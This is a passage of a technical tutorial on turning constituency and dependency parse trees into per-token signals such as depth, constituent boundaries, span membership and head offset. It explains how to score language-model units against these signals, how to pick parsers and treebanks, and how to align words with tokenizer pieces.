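# Turning parse trees into per-token signals: depth, constituent boundaries, span membership and head distance

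## What a per-token signal is and the two kinds of tree it comes from

Syntax is the part of grammar that concerns how words group into phrases and how phrases make up a sentence. Linguists and parsing programs represent the syntax of each sentence as a tree. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and computes a long list of numbers for each token at every layer, with no explicit tree to inspect. Testing whether one of those numbers follows syntax means comparing a tree for the whole sentence with a single value per token, so one must first be converted to match the form of the other.

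A per-token signal changes the shape of the tree. It is a function $f(s, T, i)$: it takes a sentence $s$, a parse tree $T$ of that sentence and the place $i$ of a token, and returns one number or one label. "How many phrases enclose this word?" is a signal, and so is "Does a clause begin here?". All the worked values come from one sentence, in which the full stop counts as a word:

The (1) dog (2) that (3) chased (4) the (5) cat (6) slept (7) . (8)

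Real models often split a word into several tokens, but here each of the eight is a single token. The relative clause "that chased the cat" separates the noun "dog" from its verb "slept", so "cat" is right next to "slept" even though the dog slept. Quantities that follow word order should differ from those that follow syntax in places like this.

### The model's side of the comparison

An activation is the value of some internal quantity of the model at one token. The simplest such quantity is a neuron. Another is a direction, which is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in a layer. A third is a latent, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines as one entry in the hidden layer of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero.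 If $x$ is the vector of activations at a token, the autoencoder computes $z = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, and then the reconstruction $\hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Each entry of $z$ is one latent. Researchers hope that a latent has a single meaning, whereas a neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

These differences hardly matter for scoring. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) calls all three "units", where a unit can be any function that turns an input into a single number.

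A signal becomes a hypothesis function when someone offers it as a guess at what a unit tracks. It has no parameters to fit, because the tree determines every value before anyone looks at the model. A probe, by contrast, is a small, usually linear model that a researcher trains to predict an annotation, such as part of speech, from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the researcher concludes that the layer carries that information. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) took an approach between these two in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained probes that could use at most $k$ neurons, and at $k = 1$ such a probe is little more than one neuron with a threshold. Their labels included the part of speech and grammatical dependency of individual tokens.

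Neither tool shows that the model uses the information it carries. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) make this point about probes in *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Only 19% of those articles use methods that intervene on the model. The same limitation applies to a hypothesis function that correlates with a neuron.

### How to score a signal

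Run the model over many parsed sentences and line up two columns, the unit's activation at each token and the signal's value at the same token. If the signal is a number, the usual score is the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i - \bar{a})(f_i - \bar{f})}{\sigma_a \sigma_f},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation at token $i$, $f_i$ is the signal there, bars mark means and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations. It reaches 1 when the activation rises in a straight line with the signal, whatever the scale. If the signal is yes or no, choose a threshold above which the unit counts as active. Precision is then the share of active tokens on which the signal is yes, and recall is the share of yes tokens on which the unit is active. The F1 score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$.

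The signal "inside a relative clause" is yes on words 3 to 6. A hypothetical unit that is active on words 1 to 6 would have precision 4/6, recall 1 and F1 0.8 for this signal. Another, active only on words 5 and 6, would have precision 1, recall 1/2 and F1 0.67. Both could be good syntactic units tested against the wrong hypothesis, since the first fits the whole subject, "The dog that chased the cat", and the second fits the object, "the cat". Gurnee and colleagues interpret the two patterns in much the same way. Low precision with high recall points to a unit that tracks something more general than the label (or several unrelated things), and high precision with low recall may point to something more specific.

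Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation, but their results are still the best guide to choosing a score. They took the correct label for each unit, then either deleted half of its yes values at random or added about as many false ones, and checked whether each of 18 metrics went down. Correlation and F1 passed both tests. Precision and recall each failed one of them when used alone, and plain accuracy failed both. Accuracy is misleading when a label is rare. A relative clause opens at one word in eight of the running sentence, so a unit that is never active would be right on 7/8 of the tokens. Correlation also failed when half of the sample came from the unit's highest activations, a common shortcut, so it is better to score on ordinary running text.

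Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, did badly in the same tests. Sun and colleagues used it to find latents that follow the distance from the last full stop, but I don't think this contradicts the test results.

Their latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and the distance changes at almost every word. In the tests, by contrast, rank correlation does poorly mainly on rare yes/no labels, where the many tokens labelled "no" dominate the ordering.

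### The sentence as nested phrases

A phrase-structure tree groups words into phrases and those phrases into larger ones. Written with brackets, the tree of the running sentence is:

```
(S (NP (NP The dog)
       (SBAR (WHNP that)
             (S (VP chased
                    (NP the cat)))))
   (VP slept)
   .)
```

Each opening bracket starts a phrasal node, and the words between it and its closing bracket form a constituent. The labels follow the conventions of the Penn Treebank, a large hand-parsed collection of English text.

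| Label | In plain words | Words it covers here |
|---|---|---|
| S | a clause | 1–8 and 4–6 |
| NP | a noun phrase: a noun with whatever belongs to it | 1–6, 1–2 and 5–6 |
| VP | a verb phrase: a verb with its objects and modifiers | 4–6 and 7 |
| SBAR | a clause together with the word that introduces it | 3–6 |
| WHNP | a noun phrase made of a relative or question word, such as "that" or "who" | 3 |

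That makes nine phrasal nodes over eight words. The full stop is a direct child of the top S. The inner S and its VP cover the same words because the relative clause has no subject after "that", and any signal that counts nodes will count both. A full tree also has a part-of-speech label (determiner, noun, verb) for each word below the phrases, but the brackets above omit these labels and the counts of phrasal nodes exclude them.

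### The sentence as links between words

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) describes a dependency tree as a set of links between words, each with a direction and a type. The tree has no phrases. Each link, called an arc, joins a word to its head, the word it modifies or completes. Exactly one word, the root, has no head. The scheme here is Universal Dependencies (UD), an annotation standard that applies one set of relations across many languages. Annotators have applied it by hand to the English Web Treebank, which contains 16,622 sentences from blogs, emails, reviews and similar sources.

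| No. | Word | Head | Relation | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | dog (2) | det | determiner of a noun |
| 2 | dog | slept (7) | nsubj | subject of a verb |
| 3 | that | chased (4) | nsubj | subject of a verb |
| 4 | chased | dog (2) | acl:relcl | verb of a relative clause that describes a noun |
| 5 | the | cat (6) | det | determiner of a noun |
| 6 | cat | chased (4) | obj | object of a verb |
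| 7 | slept | none | root | main verb of the sentence |
| 8 | . | slept (7) | punct | punctuation |

The two trees represent the same facts differently. In the dependency tree, a single arc joins "dog" to "slept" across four intervening words. In the phrase-structure tree, the path from "dog" to "slept" goes up through two noun phrases to the top S, then down through a verb phrase. In *Distinguishing Syntactic Operations in the Brain*, Lopopolo, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021) draw the same contrast for a verb and its object, and treat the two kinds of tree as carrying different information.

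The two kinds of tree also differ in how easily they turn into per-token values. In a dependency tree, every word except the root has exactly one arc to a head, so the arc's properties, such as its length, direction and relation, can be assigned to that word. In a constituency tree, most phrases cover several words and most words lie inside several phrases, so one has to choose whether to count the phrases around each word, mark where phrases start and end, or pick out one type of phrase.

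### Four families of signal

Those choices give four families of signals. Depth signals count the phrasal nodes above a word, or the arcs between it and the root. Boundary signals count the constituents that open or close at a word. Span-membership signals mark whether a word lies inside a constituent of a given type. Head-distance signals give the number of positions between a word and its head, and whether the head is to the left or right.

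Researchers used functions of this sort before they studied transformers. In chunking, a program finds short phrases by labelling each word as the beginning of a phrase, the inside of one or neither, and parsing by tagging extends this labelling to whole trees. Neuroscientists use word-by-word counts from parse trees to predict brain activity, as Lopopolo and colleagues did with people listening to Dutch stories. Studies of recurrent networks, an earlier design that reads text one word at a time, used both kinds of tree. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, tagged every word with its part of speech and the relation on its arc, then compared how much leaving out words of each kind changed a network's representation of a sentence. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax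 units in LSTM language models*, predicted syntactic depth from the units of such a network.

### The tree is a convention

A parse tree depends on annotation rules, and linguists disagree about those rules. Lopopolo and colleagues analyse "The man saw a brown dog in the park" with "in" as the head of "park", while UD makes "park" the head of "in". The head of "in" is therefore to its left in the first analysis and to its right in the second, so a signal for head direction changes sign at that word. Phrase-structure trees also depend on such choices. Lopopolo and colleagues allow each phrase at most two parts, whereas the top S of the running sentence has three (the subject, the verb phrase and the full stop). A two-part version would need an extra node, which would put some words one level deeper.

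Such choices change results. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) compared UD with SUD, a variant that makes function words such as prepositions the heads, by fitting probes to two older models, BERT and ELMo, in 13 languages. UD fitted better overall, but SUD tended to fit better for Basque, and Finnish, Korean and Turkish showed no clear preference. The preference also correlated closely with the difference in tree height between the two schemes, so the models' representations may resemble UD, or flatter trees may just be easier for this kind of probe to fit. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) found that the choice of formalism also substantially affected results in semantic role labelling (identifying who did what to whom).

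A model may also represent distinctions that the convention leaves out. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained probes on 13 language models so that the distance between two words' projected activations approximated the number of UD arcs between them. They applied the probes to triples of questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?". In all three, the intended parse has one arc between the embedded subject ("him" or "he") and its verb, so a probe that recovered only UD distance would give the same value each time. Compared with the first question, the probe distance was larger in the second and smaller in the third, in every model and at a majority of layers.

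The differences are modest, roughly 5 to 20% of the baseline distance. Chen and Chin explain them with phase theory, which holds that the grammar builds a sentence in stages and that words completed in the same stage belong more closely together. This explanation is less secure than the measurement, because it requires two opposing effects in the third question, one that loosens the link between subject and verb and one that tightens it, and the theory does not predict which is stronger. The measurement matters for per-token signals even if the explanation is wrong. Under the intended parse, the embedded subject has a dependency depth of 2 in all three questions, so a unit that responded differently to them would count as a poor match for dependency depth, even if it was tracking a syntactic difference.

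## Obtaining the trees and matching them to a model's tokens

Parse trees can come from a treebank, which is a collection of sentences that people have parsed by hand, or from an automatic parser, which is a program that produces a tree for any sentence. Treebank trees contain fewer errors, but their supply is fixed, so the choice depends mostly on how much text a test needs and what kind.

### Hand-annotated treebanks

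The usual source of English phrase-structure trees is the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, about a million words of newspaper text from 1989. The annotators made the trees by correcting the output of an early parser. By convention, researchers train parsers on sections 2 to 21, tune them on section 22 and test them on section 23, which has 2,416 sentences. They can also convert the trees into dependency trees using existing rules.

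The English Web Treebank is about a quarter of that size, at 254,820 words (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*). It has 12,544 sentences for training, 2,001 for development and 2,077 for testing. The Linguistic Data Consortium distributes Penn-style phrase-structure trees for the same text, which helps in tests that compare signals from both kinds of tree.

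The treebank is large enough for common signals. The standard error of a correlation near zero is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the 25,094 words in the test part alone would give an error of 0.006 if the words were independent. Words aren't independent, but the error is still only about 0.02 if each sentence counts as a single observation. Rare units are more difficult, because a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would be active about 25 times in the whole treebank, and possibly never in a relative clause.

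The text is also old, and models have probably trained on it. Anyone can download the English Web Treebank, annotation included, and *Wall Street Journal* sentences have appeared as examples in decades of research papers. If a model has memorised a sentence, its activations may partly reflect the words it predicts next, which would inflate the score of any signal that depends on later words. It's hard to say how large this effect is. One test is to score the same unit on text newer than the model's training data. That text needs an automatic parser, and the treebank sentences need the same one, because otherwise a lower score on the new text could come from worse trees.

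### Automatic parsers

Parsers do very well on newspaper text. In *Bringing Emerging Architectures to Sequence Labeling in NLP*, Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) report 95.59 F1 for a phrase-structure parser on the Penn Treebank and a labelled attachment score (LAS) of 95.36 for a dependency parser. F1 here is computed over phrases, and a predicted phrase is correct if its first word, last word and label all match. LAS is the percentage of words given the right head and relation, while the unlabelled score (UAS) ignores the relation. Across ten treebanks in ten languages, the same two parsers average 91.85 F1 and 89.85 LAS.

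The English scores overstate how accurate parsers are on other kinds of text, because the training and test sentences come from the same newspaper. One popular parser, by Kitaev and Klein, reaches about 95 F1 under these conditions, and *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) used it to parse whole training corpora. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) tested a reimplementation of it, trained on the Penn Treebank, on five other kinds of text. F1 averaged 87.1, so the average error was more than twice that on newspaper text. The scores were 92.1 on legal writing, 86 to 87 on dialogue, forum posts and literature, and 84.3 on reviews.

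Dependency parsing of web text is similar. Afridi, Ali and Passarotti (2026), in *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing*, ran Stanza 1.11.1, a widely used parser, on the test part of the English Web Treebank. It scored 90.7 UAS and 88.0 LAS, so about one word in eleven got the wrong head. Punctuation was not counted, and Stanza was given the correct division into words, which a parser starting from raw text has to work out itself. Speech can be harder still. *CAIT* (2026) describes systematic errors that Stanza makes on conversations between children and adults, and a parser trained on such conversations makes fewer of them.

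Prompting a language model for the tree is so far a poor substitute for running a parser. Afridi and colleagues' best result was 73.2 LAS, from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with three parsed examples in the prompt. The models they tried are well behind the best models of 2026, so the gap may have narrowed. Even so, a model whose activations are being tested shouldn't also supply the trees they are tested against.

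*A generalized transition framework for identifying reduction domains in non-binary constituency parsing* (2026) compares six phrase-structure parsers that all score about 95 F1 on the Penn Treebank. They score around 96 on sentences of at most 10 tokens, but around 92 on sentences of 41 or more. About 5.5% of the true phrases have no predicted phrase over the same words, while wrong labels account for only another 0.8%. Most errors therefore affect the shape of the tree, which every depth and boundary signal depends on.

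The parser in *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid, 2026) is less accurate on long phrases than on short ones, which matters most for S and SBAR because they tend to cover many words. Ezquerro and colleagues found that parsers built on one-directional models lose much more accuracy on long arcs than parsers that read the sentence in both directions. Even if the model being tested reads in only one direction, the parser doesn't have to, so there is little reason to choose a one-directional parser.

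Two parsers with nearly equal scores can also disagree on many sentences. The six parsers above form three pairs, each trained on the same trees with a different way of marking where a phrase begins. Within a pair, the average scores differ by at most 0.2 points, yet the brackets are identical on only 60 to 65% of sentences. An easy test of robustness is to compute a signal from two parsers' trees and score the unit against both. Keeping only the sentences on which the parsers agree would favour short and easy sentences.

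Parser errors are also systematic. Chen and Chin used an automatic parser, spaCy, to check that the dependency distances in their question triples were constant. The distance between the embedded subject and its verb was constant in 98.8% of the triples. For pairs that involved the question word, the remaining errors tended to make the path shorter in questions like "What did she expect him to eat?" than in "What did she think he ate?". Errors that depend on the construction can create or hide a difference between constructions, and adding more sentences does not remove them.

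### How one error spreads

Consider "saw the man with the telescope". If the seeing was done with the telescope, "with the telescope" attaches to the verb. If the man had the telescope, it attaches to the noun:

```
(VP saw (NP the man) (PP with (NP the telescope)))
(VP saw (NP (NP the man) (PP with (NP the telescope))))
```

PP stands for prepositional phrase. The noun reading has one more phrasal node, an NP over the last five words. The dependency trees differ only in the head of "telescope", which is "saw" in the verb reading and "man" in the noun reading. The table gives the value under the verb reading, followed by a slash and the value under the noun reading where the two differ. Constituent depth counts the VP and the nodes below it.

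| Signal | saw | the | man | with | the | telescope | Words that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent depth | 1 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 |
| Dependency depth | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 3 |
| Opens | 1 | 1 / 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Closes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 / 4 | 1 |
| Inside an NP | no | yes | yes | no / yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Head offset | none | +1 | −2 | +2 | +1 | −5 / −3 | 1 |

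An extra phrasal node over $k$ words adds one to the constituent depth of each word, but only one opening and one closing boundary in total. A wrong head changes the head offset of one word, but can change the dependency depth of that word and all its descendants.

So depth requires more accurate trees than the other signals do, especially for deeply nested words. A word's constituent depth is certain to be right only if the parser finds every node above it and adds no false ones. Suppose that a parser finds each node with probability 0.945, roughly the rate of the six parsers above, and that errors are independent. It then finds all the nodes above a word about 84% of the time at depth 3, but only about 64% of the time at depth 8. These numbers are rough because real errors cluster.

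How much this matters depends on the score. If a test averages a unit's activation over all words of depth 4, a shift of one puts words in the wrong group. Correlation is less sensitive, because shifting every word equally doesn't change it. Over these six words, the two columns for constituent depth correlate at 0.97, while the two columns for opens correlate at only 0.86, even though just one value differs. Across many sentences, the shifts vary and no longer cancel, so it's best to measure their effect on the score directly.

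To do so, run the parser over treebank sentences, compute the signal from the parser's trees ($\hat{f}$) and from the hand-made ones ($f$), and correlate the two. If the parser's errors have nothing to do with the activation $a$, then

$$r(a, \hat{f}) = r(a, f) \cdot r(f, \hat{f}).$$

If the parser's version of a signal correlates at 0.90 with the correct version, a unit whose correlation with the correct signal is 0.60 would score 0.54, assuming the parser's errors are unrelated to the unit's activation. That assumption can fail because the parser and the language model may misanalyze a sentence in the same way, and the unit would then match the wrong tree better than the right one.

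### From words to tokens

Treebanks divide text into words, and a model's tokenizer divides it into tokens that may not line up with them. The most reliable way to connect the two is through the characters of the original text:

1. Write the sentence as ordinary text, without the treebank's special spacing and symbols.
2. Record the first and last character of each treebank word.
3. Ask the tokenizer for the character range (the offsets) of each token.
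4. Assign each token to the word whose characters it covers.

In "The dog that chased the cat slept.", the word "chased" covers characters 13 to 19, counting from 0 and excluding the end point. If the tokenizer splits it into "ch" and "ased", the pieces cover 13 to 15 and 15 to 19.

 Many tokenizers also attach the space before a word to its first piece. Since no treebank word owns a space, step 4 still works.

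The first step is easy for the English Web Treebank, which stores the original text of each sentence. The Penn Treebank puts a space before each full stop and writes an opening bracket as "-LRB-", so a model given this text will process something unlike ordinary English. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, therefore give the model natural-looking text and align that text with the treebank's, character by character, using the smallest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

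A token can belong to two words, mainly in contractions. Both treebanks divide "don't" into "do" and "n't", but a tokenizer may produce "don" and "'t". The token "don" then contains all of "do" and the first letter of "n't". We can assign it to the word that supplies most of its characters, here "do", or we can treat "don't" as one unit or leave it out.

In "They don't go", most signals are the same under any of these choices. "Do" and "n't" have the same constituent depth and the same dependency depth, and the verb phrase that begins at "do" also begins at "don". Only the head offset differs, because "go" is two words after "do" and one word after "n't".

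Leaving out whole sentences is simpler but can bias the sample. Diego-Simón and colleagues dropped sentences that contained web or email addresses and sentences they could not align, which left 15,547 of the 16,622. Losing 6.5% is tolerable, but if the lost sentences are mainly those with contractions, the sample will underrepresent negation and informal writing.

### Words in several pieces

When a word has several tokens, either each piece needs a signal value or each word needs a single activation. Suppose that "chased" becomes "ch" and "ased", and that each piece gets a value:

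| Signal | "ch" | "ased" | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | 2 | 0 | first piece only |
| Closes | 0 | 0 | last piece only |
| Constituent depth | 5 | 5 | copy to both |
| Inside a relative clause | yes | yes | copy to both |
| Head offset | −2 | −2 | copy to both, counted in words |

Copying the opens value of 2 to both pieces would create two constituents that don't exist. If head offset were counted in tokens, the offset from "dog" to "slept" would grow from +5 to +6 because the tokenizer split a word between them, and the signal would partly measure how rare the intervening words are. A unit may well track distance in tokens, but that is a separate hypothesis and needs its own signal.

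The alternative is to pool the pieces' activations into one value per word. Averaging is common. Diego-Simón and colleagues averaged the pieces, as did Chen and Chin in all 13 of their left-to-right models. Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Meaning Composition in the Human Brain with Composition Scores*, instead paired each word's syntactic values with the model's state at the word's last piece.

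In a left-to-right model, a word's last piece has a clear advantage because it is the first token whose activation can depend on the whole word. At "ch", the word could still be "cheered" or "chose", and averaging the pieces mixes that earlier activation with the later one. In a bidirectional model such as BERT, every piece's activation can depend on the whole word, so the last piece doesn't have this advantage.

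Averaging is also awkward for units that are usually zero. A latent with the value 6 on the last piece and 0 on the others would average 3 for a word in two pieces and 2 for a word in three. The average therefore depends on the number of pieces, which tends to be higher for long or rare words. Using only the last piece avoids this but misses a latent that is active only at the start of a word. It makes sense to pool both ways and check whether the score changes, since this takes little extra work.

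It is better to compute a sparse autoencoder's latents at each piece of a word and then pool them than to average the pieces' vectors first. The autoencoder applies a non-linear function, so the two orders give different results, and the averaged vector may be unlike anything the autoencoder was trained on. The order does not matter for a direction, because the weighted sum of the averaged vector equals the average of the weighted sums.

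### Sentences and contexts

A treebank comes with its sentences already separated. In raw text, a program has to find the sentence boundaries, and abbreviations, headings and missing full stops can cause errors. If the program cuts a sentence in two, the parser builds two trees, and depth in the second is counted from a new root. If it joins two sentences, the parser has to link them with an arc that shouldn't exist. Gao and colleagues used audiobook text without punctuation, and gave the model one sentence at a time to reduce ambiguity.

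Giving the model single sentences keeps the alignment simple, but a word's position in the sentence is then the same as its position in the context. A unit that counts tokens from the start of the context can't be distinguished from one that counts from the last full stop, like the latents Sun and colleagues found. Putting several sentences in one context separates the two counts. The sentences should stay in their original order, because a shuffled treebank is not a normal document, and each signal must restart with each new tree. For example, an arc never crosses from one sentence to another.

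Most parsers will return a tree even for text that has no sentence structure, such as a line of code, a table or a shopping list. Tokens in such text should have a missing value rather than a zero, because a zero would count as evidence about shallow or unbracketed words. Any unit that looks syntactic on prose is also worth scoring separately on these tokens, since a unit that follows both depth in sentences and nested brackets in code may track nesting in general.

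The first token of a context needs special care. In many transformers, later tokens give it a large share of their attention, and a few of its activations are far larger than those at other tokens, almost regardless of which word it is. These extreme values can seriously distort correlations, particularly with opens, because the first word of a sentence begins the whole tree. In the running sentence, "The" opens three constituents and no other word opens more than two. A hypothetical unit with a value of 100 at "The" and 0 at the other seven words would correlate with opens at 0.67, even though it carries no information about syntax.

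If the tokenizer has a beginning-of-text marker, adding it usually moves the unusual activations onto the marker, which can then be left out of the scoring. It is safer to put an unrelated sentence first and score only from the second sentence onwards.

### Finding misalignment

An alignment error rarely produces an error message, because the columns still contain numbers. It just lowers the scores. Some checks need only the trees. The openings in a sentence must add up to its number of phrasal nodes, and so must the closings. Both totals are 9 in the running sentence. There must be exactly one root, and each word's position plus its head offset must give the position of another word in the same sentence. These checks should be repeated after the signals are moved from words to tokens, because that step can introduce a doubled opening.

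Another way to check the alignment is to train a probe to detect the word "the" from the vectors at the start of the network, before any layer has mixed information between tokens. The probe should be almost perfect, since each vector there depends on the token itself. If it isn't, the rows of vectors and labels probably don't match. Printing a few dozen sentences with each token beside its word and signal values also reveals many errors quickly, particularly around quotation marks and contractions.

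The most useful alignment check is to shift the signal by one or two tokens in each direction and score it again. Signals are commonly off by exactly one token, often because the tokenizer added a marker at the beginning that the signal has no value for. This test works better with a signal that changes sharply. In the running sentence, constituent depth correlates at 0.50 with a copy of itself shifted by one word, so a misaligned depth signal can still score fairly well. The same correlation for the opens signal is −0.29, so a shift should be obvious.

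A unit can score better after a shift even when the alignment is correct. A left-to-right model may represent the end of a phrase only at the next word, and a unit that does this would match phrase ends best with a delay of one token. Comparing many units distinguishes this delay from an alignment error. If nearly all of them, including those that detect particular words, score best at the same shift, the alignment is wrong. If only a few do, the delay is probably a property of those units.

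## Depth: how deeply a word is embedded

Constituent depth is the number of phrasal nodes above a word, including the top node. Dependency depth is the number of arcs between a word and the root, so the root has depth 0.

### Two short algorithms

A word's constituent depth is the value of a counter that starts at 0 and runs through the bracketed tree from left to right, adding one at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. In the running sentence, three brackets open before "The", so "The" and "dog" both get 3. One bracket closes after "dog" and two open before "that", so "that" gets 4. One closes and two open before "chased", which gets 5, and another opens before "the cat", so both of those words get 6. Five close after "cat" and one opens before "slept", which gets 2. That bracket closes after "slept", so the full stop gets 1. If the counter isn't back at 0 after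 the last bracket, the file is damaged.

A word's dependency depth is the number of steps from the word to the root, where each step moves from a word to its head. The path from "the" (5) runs through "cat", "chased" and "dog" to "slept", so this "the" has depth 4.

| | The | dog | that | chased | the | cat | slept | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent depth | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
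| Dependency depth | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The word "dog" shows why the two counts differ. It has the same constituent depth as "The" because the same phrases contain both words. But "dog" is the head of its noun phrase, so it attaches directly to "slept", however many phrases surround it.

The two depths differ because constituent depth counts every step down from the top S to a word, while dependency depth counts only the steps that lead away from the head of the current phrase. The path to "dog" first leaves the head of the sentence ("slept") to enter the subject, then takes two steps towards the subject's own head, so its constituent depth is 3 and its dependency depth is 1. Both steps down to "slept" lead towards a head, so its depths are 2 and 0. The last row of the table gives the number of steps towards a head, which equals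 the difference between the two depths as long as the two trees agree about which word heads each phrase.

Dependency depth therefore follows word class closely. A determiner is normally one level deeper than its noun, so depth rises and falls from word to word, and a unit that only distinguishes determiners from nouns would partly correlate with it. Dependency depth also differs between members of a list. In "cats, dogs and birds", UD makes "cats" the head of the other two nouns, so they are one level deeper, although a flat noun phrase gives all three the same constituent depth.

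### Choices that change constituent depth

A word's bracket count depends on which nodes you keep. Including part-of-speech labels adds one to every word's count, so it doesn't change correlations. The same is true of the extra pair of brackets that treebank files often put around the whole tree.

Single-child chains, such as the inner S above its VP in the running sentence, matter more. Merging the two nodes lowers the depth of "chased" from 5 to 4 and "the cat" from 6 to 5. Also removing phrases that consist of a single word would lower "that" and "slept" by one. The case for merging is that a chain adds labels but no grouping, so a model that represented only the grouping would need only one level for the chain.

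An argument against merging is that it makes depth depend on an optional word. In "She said he left", the SBAR contains only an S because no word introduces the clause, so merging the two lowers "he" from 5 to 4. In "She said that he left", the SBAR also contains "that", so "he" stays at 5. In the running sentence, the merged and unmerged versions correlate at 0.98, so the choice will rarely affect whether a unit looks syntactic, but it can change which level a word belongs to.

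Binarising a tree adds nodes until no phrase has more than two parts. In the top S, grouping "slept" with the full stop adds one to the depth of both. Grouping the subject with "slept" instead adds one to the depth of every word except the full stop.

| Version of constituent depth | The | dog | that | chased | the | cat | slept | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As defined | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
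| S and VP merged | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| One-word phrases removed too | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Binarised, "slept" with "." | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Binarised, subject with "slept" | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The effect is worse in long flat phrases. The Penn Treebank treats "the big old red barn" as one noun phrase with five parts, so all five words have the same depth. Binarising from one side gives them depths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 within the phrase, and binarising from the other gives 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Depth then mostly reflects a word's position in the phrase, and whether it rises or falls from left to right depends on a setting in the conversion program. Flat trees are safer for this signal unless binary structure is part of the hypothesis.

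The last choice is when to delete empty categories, the Penn Treebank's marks for elements that the analysis posits but that aren't pronounced, such as the subject of "chased". They must be deleted because a model has no tokens for them. Deleting a mark doesn't itself change the depth of any real word, because the mark is beside the words, not above them. But the order matters if you also merge single-child chains. With the mark in place, the inner S has two children and isn't merged, so if you merge chains before deleting the marks, "chased" stays at depth 5.

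### Whether levels are comparable

All of these versions assume that one level is worth the same everywhere. The assumption is strong, as three words with constituent depth 5 show:

- "sleeping" in "The dog may have been sleeping", where each auxiliary verb adds a VP
- "jar" in "The lid of the jar on the shelf broke", where the levels come from noun modifiers
- "left" in "She said he left", where they come from an embedded clause

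Only the third word, "left", involves embedding one clause in another. "Sleeping", for example, is the main verb of its sentence. A unit that responds strongly to "left" and weakly to the other two will correlate less well with constituent depth, even though it may track clause embedding very well.

Dependency depth ranks the same words differently, with 0 for "sleeping", 2 for "jar" and 1 for "left". It ignores the auxiliaries, which is arguably an improvement, but it counts every arc equally, which is itself an assumption. In the running sentence, "The" and "chased" both have depth 2, although "The" is the determiner of the subject and "chased" is the verb of a relative clause.

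Diego-Simón and colleagues' 2024 polar probe reads the type of a syntactic relation from the direction between two words' vectors. They compared sentences such as "The book fascinates my teacher" with versions that added a relative clause after "book" and a further phrase inside that clause. Similar relations had similar directions at each level of nesting, which suggests that models reuse one code for, say, the link between subject and verb wherever it occurs. But a model could do that without counting levels, so the result doesn't settle whether models represent depth 5 the same way in every sentence.

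An easy way to test the assumption for a particular unit is to group all the words at one depth by the kind of node above them and compare the unit's mean activation across groups. If the mean differs a lot between words under stacked noun modifiers and words in embedded clauses, depth is the wrong hypothesis, however strongly the unit's activation correlates with depth overall.

### Clause depth

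Clause depth, a narrower signal, avoids part of the problem. It is the number of clauses that contain a word, including the main clause. An SBAR and the S directly inside it count as one clause. The words of the running sentence have clause depths of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1. "Sleeping", "jar" and "left" have clause depths of 1, 1 and 2.

A dependency tree gives nearly the same signal. A word's depth is one plus the number of clause-marking arcs (in UD, mainly `csubj`, `ccomp`, `xcomp`, `advcl` and `acl`) on the path from the word up to the root. For the running sentence the result is identical, because `acl:relcl` is the only such arc. A signal that is the same for both kinds of tree depends less on the annotation scheme, which is an advantage over the other two depths.

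Clause depth needs a special rule for coordination, since the Penn Treebank puts an extra S above "Dogs bark and cats purr" although neither clause is inside the other. Treebanks also differ on what counts as a clause. UD labels "tired" in "He looks tired" as `xcomp`, a clausal relation, but the Penn Treebank has no clause there. Clause depth also counts a relative clause and a reported statement the same way.

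Clause depth loses detail because most words in ordinary text have a depth of 1 or 2. This makes it close to a yes/no label for whether a word is in a subordinate clause, much like span membership.

### Yngve's depth

Yngve (1960), in *A Model and an Hypothesis for Language Structure*, defined depth in a way that gives almost opposite results for some sentences. He modelled speaking as a machine that produces a sentence from left to right by expanding grammar rules, and that stores each part it has committed to but not yet produced. While it produces the subject, for instance, it stores the verb phrase that must follow. The depth of a word is the number of parts in memory at that word.

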